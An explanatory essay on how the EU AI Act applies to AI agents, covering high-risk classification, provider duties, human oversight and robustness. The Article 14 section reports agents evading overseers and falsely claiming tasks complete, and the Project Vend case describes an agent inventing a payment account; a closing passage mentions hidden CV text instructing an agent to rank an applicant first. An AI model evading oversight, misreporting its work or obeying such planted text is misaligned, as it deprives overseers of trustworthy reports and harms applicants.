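# Whether the EU AI Act can keep pace with AI agents, and whether oversight requires governments to coordinate

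## How the EU AI Act works and what an AI agent is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021. According to the chronology at European Sources Online, the member states' governments settled their position in December 2022, the European Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have taken effect in stages since. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, came into wide use only after lawmakers had finished the text.

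Lawmakers modelled much of the Act on EU product safety law, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Under that law, the maker of a lift or a toy checks it against legal requirements before selling it, usually using a technical standard. National inspectors can test the product later and order it off the market. The AI Act applies the same sequence to software. It mainly regulates AI systems, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines broadly as machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence their physical or virtual surroundings. Most duties begin when a company places a system on the market, meaning when it first makes the system available in the EU.

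### Four tiers for systems

The EU AI Act defines four levels of risk for AI systems, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. A system's level depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies.

The Act's highest risk tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

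The second tier covers high-risk systems. A system can qualify because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas, with uses that include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing loan applicants. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight, and providers must assess them against these requirements before sale. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most of the Act's substantive duties on systems apply only in this tier.

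A third group of systems must meet transparency rules. Chatbots have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content needs a machine-readable mark. A system can be subject to both these rules and the high-risk ones, as with a chatbot that screens job applicants. All other systems, which the Commission says are the majority, fall into the lowest tier and face almost no specific rules. Whatever the tier of their systems, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

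### A separate layer for models

The tiers classify systems by use, which works poorly for large language models because they have no single use. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers therefore added a second set of rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. These rules apply to the model regardless of how people later use it.

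All providers of such models must document certain information and pass it to the authorities or to the companies that build on the model. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The most capable models are classed as having systemic risk, and any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this group. Their providers must also address dangers of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical and biological incidents, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for these companies to show that they comply.

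### Who carries the duties, and where

The Act divides responsibility between two main roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops a system or a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. One company can be both. People who use AI for purely private purposes, such as having an agent book a family holiday, have no duties as deployers.

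Companies outside the EU fall under the Act in two ways, set out in *Article 2*, an annotated copy of the provision on scope from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The first covers anyone who places an AI system or a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The second covers providers and deployers of AI systems in other countries when the output is used in the EU. Suppose a recruitment firm in Toronto runs a hiring agent for a client in Milan and sends over a ranked list of candidates. The Act covers the firm even if it has never offered the agent to anyone in Italy. Gardhouse and colleagues say this output rule also covers models, but the clause names only AI systems. On its wording, a developer that keeps a model off the EU market has a better argument for being outside the Act than a company that runs an agent from abroad for European clients.

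The same article excludes from the Act systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency duties.

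Which authority enforces the AI Act depends on the type of AI and who made it. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. National market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety in many sectors, enforce the rules on most AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them for the EU's own institutions.

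A 2026 amendment moved part of the supervision of AI systems to the AI Office in Brussels. The new rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office sole authority over a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the GPAI model underneath it. The AI Office also has authority over systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. The first power has exceptions, including AI in regulated products and in the administration of justice, and certain systems that banks and police forces provide. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise an agent that OpenAI sells on top of its own model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent built on the same model. The AI Office supervises only the provider, unless the deployer belongs to the same group, so a shop that uses OpenAI's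 agent still answers to the authority in its own country.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed these rules.

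| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of GPAI models; rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's power to enforce the rules on GPAI models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
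| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply in December 2026, and even after the two later dates they will not cover every system in use. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027, sells it only to private firms and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside the requirements for years.

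### What an AI agent is

The Act does not define an AI agent. The Omnibus introduced the phrase "Agentic AI" in one place, a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. The phrase appears there as an example under "other emerging AI technologies" and is not defined.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable definition of an AI agent, based on five features. An agent plans by breaking a goal into smaller tasks and deciding their order. It uses outside tools such as databases, web browsers and payment services. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, although the degree of freedom varies and some agents ask for confirmation before every action. It changes things in the outside world, for example by sending an email or making a payment. Finally, it adjusts to feedback, so after a failed step it may retry,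 take another approach or hand the matter to a human. Nannini and colleagues regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a reply on its help desk for companies, describes agents more loosely, as systems that take in information from their environment and carry out actions that may affect it. A chatbot that can look up tomorrow's weather might fit this description, though it would lack most of the five features. The difference has no direct legal effect, because no duty in the Act depends on whether a system is an agent.

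An AI agent can act on a request, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies to it. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle has arrived cracked. A chatbot replies with the returns policy and a link to a form, which an employee later reads before deciding. An agent finds the order in the shop's records, checks the policy, works out that the customer is entitled to a refund, instructs the payment service, updates the order and sends a confirmation. If the payment fails because the customer's card has expired, the agent may offer store credit or pass the case to a member of staff. Unless it passes the case on, no employee needs to see it. A chatbot's mistake misinforms the customer, while an agent can pay out money wrongly and repeat the error in hundreds of other cases before anyone checks.

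Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw a mild version of this in 2025, when it had Claude run a small shop in its office. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. With newer models and a second agent as "CEO", the office shop did much better, but the same set-up at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums are trivial and newer models have since been released, but the losses built up over weeks of individually ordinary transactions, in response to what customers tried. A check of the product before sale is poorly suited to finding that kind of fault.

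### Two regulated objects in one agent

Agent developers commonly build on a model that another company has trained. Suppose a software firm in Dublin built the refund agent on a Californian developer's model, and a shop in Lyon uses it. The Act regulates both the model and the system. The Californian company is the model's provider, and the AI Office supervises it under the rules for GPAI models. The Dublin firm is the system's provider and answers to a national authority. The shop in Lyon is the deployer. The agent would probably fall in the transparency tier, where the main duty under the Act would be to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. Nannini and colleagues point out that such an agent can become high-risk if it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. A similarly designed agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk from the start.

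The split reflects what each company knows. The model's developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, and some safeguards, such as preventing the model from reproducing sensitive training data, work best at the model level. But the developer cannot foresee every combination of tools and permissions that others will give the model. The Dublin firm knows that its agent can issue payments, but it depends on the Californian company for information about the model's weaknesses. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm, reports that on 31 July 2026 the Commission opened a complaints channel for companies that build on GPAI models and cannot get the information they need from the models' providers.

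### Three tests of keeping pace

The Commission holds that the Act's existing definitions of a system and a model cover agents, though it calls its thinking "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues agree that agents meet every element of the definition of an AI system. They think lawmakers deliberately left agents undefined and described systems in neutral terms so that the Act would not need rewriting for each new design. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems but are much more worried. They argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each duty can go to an identifiable company. Agents that pick up new tools and adapt as they work strain all three assumptions. The two positions are compatible, since the Act can apply to agents and still fit them badly.

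There are therefore three tests of whether the Act can keep pace with agents. The first is coverage, meaning whether the Act applies to agents and imposes duties relevant to what they do. The second is revision, meaning whether the EU can change the Act, and the standards and guidance that give it detail, as fast as agents change. The third is enforcement, meaning whether authorities can apply the rules in time to affect how companies build and run agents. The Act can pass one test and fail another. For example, a hiring agent clearly falls within the high-risk tier, but no authority can hold its provider to the high-risk requirements before December 2027.

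Whether governments must coordinate is a separate question. The Act could do well on all three tests within the EU while a developer elsewhere trained and ran a dangerous agent that never entered the European market. Some of the Act's difficulties may also come from late standards or understaffed authorities, which Europe could fix without an international agreement.

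## When an agent counts as high-risk

How much the Act requires of an agent's provider depends largely on whether the agent counts as high-risk. Article 6 sets the rules for deciding this.

### How Article 6 sorts systems

One of the two routes into the high-risk tier, through product safety law, applies only where EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Omnibus narrowed this route in 2026. Under the text the Council of the EU (2026) adopted, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most office agents fall outside this route.

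The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Each area has a short list of uses, and a system is high-risk by this route only if its provider intends it for one of them. The employment list includes recruiting and selecting people, for instance by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. An agent that orders chairs for the personnel department is not high-risk, because that use is not listed.

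A system that matches a use in Annex III may still not count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk because they carry out a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for patterns in past human decisions, or only prepare material for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to a national authority on request. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in its briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

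The fullest official reading of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox, in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, points out that under the draft a company cannot escape the high-risk tier by keeping a person in charge, because human involvement cannot change the purpose for which the company sells the system. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so such oversight could hardly also exempt a system from the tier.

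These steps usually give a clear answer for an agent built to do one job, such as recruitment. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft includes tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among its examples of high-risk systems.

### An agent without a fixed purpose

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition is easy to apply to a lift, because its purpose stays the same after it is sold.

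Suppose, by contrast, that a general office agent can read files, search the web and send emails. On Monday an employee asks it to book a trip, and on Tuesday to draw up a shortlist of job applicants. The provider has not changed the software in between. Only the second request concerns a use listed in Annex III, but the provider had to classify the agent before either request was made.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk for this reason. One possible answer is that the user sets the tool's intended purpose by deciding what to use it for, and may therefore take on the provider's duties. That answer is hard to reconcile with the definition of intended purpose, which relies on the provider's own documents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the matter as unsettled. A provider might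 be able to avoid the high-risk tier simply by describing its agent in terms that fall outside Annex III, or authorities might be entitled to consider how customers actually use the agent, whatever the description says.

Classification can be hard even when the use is known. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, examined 106 uses of AI and could not clearly tell whether nearly 40% of them were high-risk. That share comes from one list of cases, so it cannot be generalised to the whole market or to today's agents.

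### Whether neutral wording is enough

Nannini and colleagues think the Act's existing wording can cover agents. In their reading, the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the definition of an AI system includes both an agent that asks permission before every step and one that never asks. The reference to adaptiveness covers agents that build up a memory or adjust to feedback, and the reference to influencing an environment covers their use of tools. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, and very little on its internal design. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, for example, while a similar one that matches invoices to orders is not. They therefore advise providers to start with a complete inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it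 reaches, and whom it affects.

An advantage of this approach is that the hiring rules cover agents even if lawmakers did not foresee them. A rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whether a simple scoring formula or a team of agents sorted the applications, and the same rules apply in both cases.

The European Commission also holds that the existing definitions cover agents. On its help desk, it notes that the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to agents in any risk tier. These bans may require developers to build safeguards into their agents.

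Gardhouse and colleagues worry less about the definitions than about the possibility that agents with a large effect on people's lives will never enter the high-risk tier. The Act's main duties depend on a system's intended use, which is hard to fix in advance for a general agent. This concern adds to their broader objection that the Act assumes bounded products with stable risks.

The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend is a good test of this disagreement. The maker of a recruitment agent can draw one up before sale. The maker of a general office agent can list its tools but not the people it will affect, because that depends on future requests. Neutral wording brings both agents under the Act, but the second maker cannot determine its agent's tier from that wording alone.

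Better classification would still leave a gap, because Annex III sorts systems by field of use and gives little weight to an agent's power to act. In Nannini and colleagues' overview of agent types, a coding agent that writes software, runs it and puts it on a company's test servers has transparency duties under the AI Act, and possibly duties under a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of products. A simple program that sorts CVs is high-risk. The coding agent could quickly do much more damage, but it is not classed as high-risk because Annex III does not list writing software.

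Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want to shift the focus of oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks to agents and passes their results along, because they see new risks in how agents interact. The Commission's draft guidelines go a small part of the way. Where agents supply data to a system that makes decisions, providers would have to classify the whole combination as one system, according to a law firm's blog post, WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). A company could then not keep a hiring tool out of the high-risk tier by splitting it into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler that each seem harmless when described separately. The rule would help less when the parts come from different companies that never agreed on a common purpose.

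### The Commission's draft rule for general-purpose systems

For general agents, the most important passage in the European Commission's draft is paragraph 12. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose also includes those uses, and the system is high-risk from the start. The Commission adds that this applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Ranking job applicants is surely a feasible and foreseeable use of a capable office agent.

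Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding a use in its terms of service if the rest of its presentation suggests that use. For example, an agent is high-risk if the terms forbid using it for hiring but the provider's website shows a recruiter with a list of ranked candidates. The provider would have to state the limits clearly and concretely in all its materials, from the advertising to the technical documentation.

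Two days after publication, Adam Leon Smith, who co-wrote Nannini et al., drew the broad conclusion in the title of a post, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, and called the clarification consequential (Smith, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues, who are more sceptical, welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity". It settles a large part of the question they raised, because authorities would look at everything the provider communicates, not only its stated intention.

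Whether a foreseeable high-risk use counts as intended or as misuse depends on whether the provider has properly excluded it. Reasonably foreseeable misuse under the Act means a foreseeable use outside the intended purpose, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that under the draft such misuse does not in itself become part of that purpose. But when the provider has said nothing clear about high-risk uses, their foreseeability is also a reason to count them as intended. For example, a customer who uses an agent for hiring is misusing it if the provider has properly ruled out hiring, but otherwise that foreseeable use is part of the agent's intended purpose.

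Providers of general agents could therefore either meet the high-risk requirements or exclude high-risk uses, which is much cheaper. Paragraph 12 covers how providers describe their products and does not require them to make an agent refuse forbidden requests. A provider could comply by rewriting its documents without changing any code. Most will probably do so, which would shift responsibility towards customers.

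The draft guidelines do not currently bind anyone. They leave the first assessment to the provider, under the authorities' supervision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act. A public consultation ran until 23 July 2026. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the date for adoption. A search in early December 2026 found no final version.

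### A scheduling agent asked to rank applicants

A hypothetical example shows who ends up responsible. In January 2028, a month after the rules for Annex III begin to apply, a software firm in Dublin launches an agent that arranges meetings and runs on a Californian developer's model. A hotel chain in Lyon buys the agent.

At this point the Californian developer is the provider of the model, the Dublin firm is the provider of the system, and the hotel chain is its deployer. Arranging meetings is not a use listed in Annex III, so the agent is not high-risk.

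In March the chain's head of personnel gives the agent access to a folder of 200 applications and tells it to rank them for a receptionist's job. This is now a recruitment use. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because ranking applicants means evaluating individuals from their personal data. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, guidance from an industry body for agent software, describes a similar case in which a company connects a document summariser to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. It advises reviewing the classification whenever the purpose, tools, data access or affected people change.

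Article 25 determines who is responsible for the new use. Under its first paragraph, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system in a way that makes the system high-risk, puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies one. On the usual reading, the hotel chain is therefore the provider of the ranking agent and must meet requirements written with software makers in mind. The Dublin firm is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it remains the provider of the scheduling agent that its other customers use.

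The Omnibus rewrote the second paragraph of Article 25, which sets out the original provider's duties to the new one. In the version the Council of the EU adopted, the Dublin firm must cooperate closely with the hotel chain and give it the information and help it needs to comply. Where relevant, this includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, an account of the agent's known limitations and the ways it fails, and targeted access for testing and validation.

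These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. So the outcome for the hotel chain depends on how the Dublin firm described its product, as the table shows. The last row follows the Commission's draft.

| How the Dublin firm sells the agent | Provider of the ranking agent | What the Dublin firm must do |
|---|---|---|
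| For scheduling, with no statement about high-risk uses | The hotel chain | Hand over documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing |
| For scheduling, with a clear ban on turning it into a high-risk system | The hotel chain | Nothing under Article 25(2) |
| For any office task, without consistently excluding high-risk uses | The Dublin firm | Meet all the duties of a high-risk provider |

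There is a fair reason for the exception. A firm that sells a calendar tool should not have to share its files with every customer who ignores the instructions, and a hotel chain that wants to rank applicants can buy an agent made for that purpose. But combined with the draft guidelines, the exception favours sellers. A clear and consistent ban on high-risk uses would keep a general agent out of the high-risk tier and also free its provider from helping customers who ignore the ban. Well-advised providers will include such a ban, so the new duties to cooperate would apply mainly to firms without one. A hotel chain that used a general agent to rank applicants would then have to meet the full set of obligations for software it did not build and cannot inspect.

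Another paragraph of Article 25 might help the chain. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exception for suppliers that forbid the use does not apply to this paragraph, but such a supplier has little reason to sign, and it is unclear whether the chain could make it sign.

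The change of provider may also change which authority supervises the agent. If the Californian developer had sold the scheduling agent itself, the AI Office would have supervised it, because one company would have made both the model and the system. Once the hotel chain becomes the provider of the ranking agent, the model and the system no longer seem to come from the same company, so a French authority would probably supervise the agent.

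The example assumed that the chain's head of personnel acted for the company, but often it will be less clear who made the decision. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* discusses a company where one employee screens CVs with Copilot although Microsoft's policy forbids it. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the rules a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become high-risk providers without noticing. One can also argue that the employee has misused the system without giving it a new purpose, because the intended purpose depends on the provider's documents, which an employee's request does not alter. That reading spares the company a provider's duties, but then nobody owes those duties to the applicants. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

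Agents add a version of the problem that ordinary software does not have. Suppose the head of personnel tells the agent to fill Thursday's five interview slots from the folder of 200 applications, without mentioning ranking. The agent has to choose, so it compares the applicants and invites the five it rates highest. The request looked like scheduling, which is what the Dublin firm sold. Article 25 places the provider's duties on whoever changes the system's purpose, and the chain could argue with some justification that it changed nothing. The better view is perhaps that the chain changed the purpose by leaving the choice of applicants to the agent, but the wording does not compel that answer.

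### When changed behaviour is a substantial modification

Once an agent is high-risk, it needs a new assessment after any substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market or enters service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If another company makes such a change and the system stays high-risk, that company becomes the provider.

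The concept did not apply when the hotel chain first used the scheduling agent to rank applicants, because the agent was not yet high-risk and nobody had assessed it against the requirements. It applies once the chain has assessed the ranking agent and put it to work.

Some later changes are then easy to judge. If the chain starts using the agent to decide which existing staff to promote, the agent's purpose is no longer the one the chain assessed. If the Californian developer replaces the underlying model and the rankings become less accurate, the chain probably has to assess the agent again, unless its original assessment covered such an update. Correcting a spelling mistake in the invitation emails does not require a new assessment, because it does not affect compliance.

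Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider set out in advance in its original assessment and technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The chain could plan for the agent to adjust its rankings in response to recruiters' feedback, set limits on the adjustment and test the agent at those limits. The chain would not need a new assessment as long as the agent stayed within them.

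Gradual, unplanned change is much harder to handle. Suppose the agent keeps notes on which candidates the recruiters liked, and over several months begins to mark down people with career gaps, though nobody has updated the software or given it a new task. This shift seems to meet the definition, because nobody planned it and it may well affect compliance by putting women at a disadvantage. But the agent didn't change on any single day, and the chain may notice only when a rejected applicant complains.

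Nannini and colleagues consider the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification one of the main difficulties with agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent does not currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. On this view, the provider cannot defend itself by arguing that there was no identifiable moment of change, because it should not be running an agent whose drift it cannot trace.

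The concern about stable risks is strongest here, even though the Act provides for systems that learn. The test compares an agent with the version that its provider assessed, and it works only if the provider described that version precisely. A provider has some reason to be vague, because the more loosely it describes the changes it expects, the fewer later changes will count as unplanned. An authority could reject a description so loose that it allows almost anything, but the Act does not state how precise the description must be. Companies that use such systems would also welcome guidance on substantial modification, as Mondaq's *Digital Package on Simplification EU AI Act* notes, because a company that modifies a high-risk system can take on a provider's obligations.

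## Whether an agent can meet the high-risk requirements

The provider of a high-risk agent must meet requirements that lawmakers wrote with more predictable software in mind. The hardest requirements for agents to meet are those for risk management (Article 9), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Suppose the Dublin firm now builds a recruitment agent, still on the Californian developer's model, and sells it to the hotel chain in Lyon. The agent reads applications, ranks the candidates, books interviews and emails the people it rejects. Here the Dublin firm is clearly the provider and the hotel chain is the deployer, and the agent is high-risk from the start.

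### What a stop button presupposes

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must be able to override or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

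A program that only scores applicants is easy to oversee in this sense, because nothing happens until a recruiter reads the score. The hotel chain's agent acts on its own ranking. Suppose it sends 180 rejections in two minutes, and a recruiter discovers the next morning that it misread half the applications. The stop button prevents further emails but cannot recall the ones it sent, and some of the best candidates may have accepted other jobs by the time the chain apologises.

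It is also unclear what a safe state would be for an agent. A lift can stop at the nearest floor and open its doors, but an agent halted while rescheduling interviews may have cancelled the old appointments without making new ones, and stopping there could be worse than letting it finish. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is hard when the agent keeps meeting new situations. Undoing an agent's work requires an earlier state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. They think Article 14 naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing it is technically feasible.

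That criticism is fair for an agent that acts without restrictions, but the Act does not oblige anyone to sell such an agent. Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring more control where an action is irreversible and would otherwise leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider then needs controls that work before the action, such as a confirmation prompt, because reviewing it afterwards is not enough. The Dublin firm could have the agent draft the rejections and hold them until a recruiter approves. To limit delays, Nannini and colleagues suggest holding back only the steps that depend on the pending decision. The agent could keep booking rooms for the candidates it has invited while the rejections wait.

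Approval can also fail, because a recruiter with 180 rejections to approve before lunch may simply click through them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised their own automation bias, and therefore hard to test for either. The legal scholar Fink, whom Nannini and colleagues cite, warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Careful oversight also takes time, and if the chain's recruiters have to read every application again, the agent has saved them little work.

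An agent may also work around its overseers. Models learn from text full of people and organisations evading supervision, and training by trial and reward can reinforce evasion if it raises the score. Nannini and colleagues conclude that telling an agent to respect oversight does not guarantee that it will. They also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, so a recruiter should not rely on an agent's own account of its work.

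Their answer is to place the limits outside the model, an approach they also apply to cybersecurity under Article 15. If an agent only needs to read a mailbox, the software connecting it to the mailbox should not let it send or delete anything, whatever the model generates. This is probably the most practical advice available on Article 14, but it does not help with harm that an agent does through permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to rank applicants can still rank them unfairly.

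### The hotel chain's share of the work

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system according to the instructions and suspend its use if a risk appears.

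Gardhouse and colleagues consider this too little. They argue that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, so a provider may design measures that no deployer has to put into practice. This matters more for agents than for most software, because the deployer decides which tools and permissions the agent gets and may have more control over it than anyone else. The German engineering association VDE interprets the law more strictly in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), saying that deployers have operational duties of their own.

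In practice, much will depend on how the provider writes its instructions. If the Dublin firm merely recommends regular human review, the hotel chain can appoint a trained recruiter who checks a dashboard once a week. If the instructions state that a recruiter must approve every rejection, the chain could hardly claim to be following them with the approval step switched off. The Dublin firm could also make the step impossible to switch off, but it would then risk losing customers to a competitor with a faster agent.

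### Accuracy without a right answer

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

These requirements suit a credit-scoring model well. A lender can run the model on 10,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows, count how often the model correctly predicted a default, and repeat the test every quarter to see whether its performance has dropped. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no decision that everyone would accept as correct.

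Anthropic's office shop shows the difficulty in detail. Article 15 would not apply to the shop, because selling snacks is not a use listed in Annex III, but the trial is an unusually well-documented case of an agent working for weeks on an open-ended task. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions to generate profits by stocking popular products, which included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices.

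Some of the agent's errors were clear. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. It also quoted prices for the metal cubes without checking their cost, and its biggest loss came from one large batch of them. A provider could count errors like these and declare an error rate.

Other decisions are harder to judge as right or wrong. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A discount can win a loyal customer or ruin a shop, and nobody can tell which when the agent offers it. Profit is easy to measure, but only later, and the total does not show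 which of several hundred decisions were mistakes.

An accuracy figure would therefore cover only part of such an agent's work. The recruitment agent has a similar problem, since the hotel chain will never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. But the same is true of a simple program that scores CVs, and Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that legal commentators have made this criticism of AI systems in general. Agents make the problem larger because they make many more such decisions, and each one affects the next.

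### What the second round showed about robustness

Consistency does not fill the gap, because evaluators usually measure it by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness, meaning stable behaviour as conditions change, comes closest to what matters for agents.

Anthropic's second round gives an idea of what robustness takes. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the company switched to newer models, gave the agent a customer database and a better web browser, and let it see what it had paid for each item. The agent still had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to be involved in every purchase. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. One of the most helpful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before it made an offer.

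The second agent, the "CEO", was less successful. After its arrival the number of discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. Article 15 suggests backups and other technical redundancy as a way to achieve robustness. This works for servers because a spare is unlikely to fail at the same moment as the main one, but a second copy of a model will tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

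People could also still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. The set-up had learned to make money among Anthropic's staff, but it then lost money in a trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters set out to get goods for free. According to the newspaper's headline, the losses were in the hundreds of dollars, which is lower than the figure that Gardhouse and colleagues give.

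The Dublin firm would face the same difficulty. Good results in its own tests would be weak evidence of how the agent performs in Lyon, where applicants have far more at stake than an office worker who wants a cheap metal cube. Some may hide white text in their CVs telling the agent to rank them first. Today's models may resist such tricks much better than those of 2025, but the provider would still have to show that its agent resists them in the setting in which it is sold.

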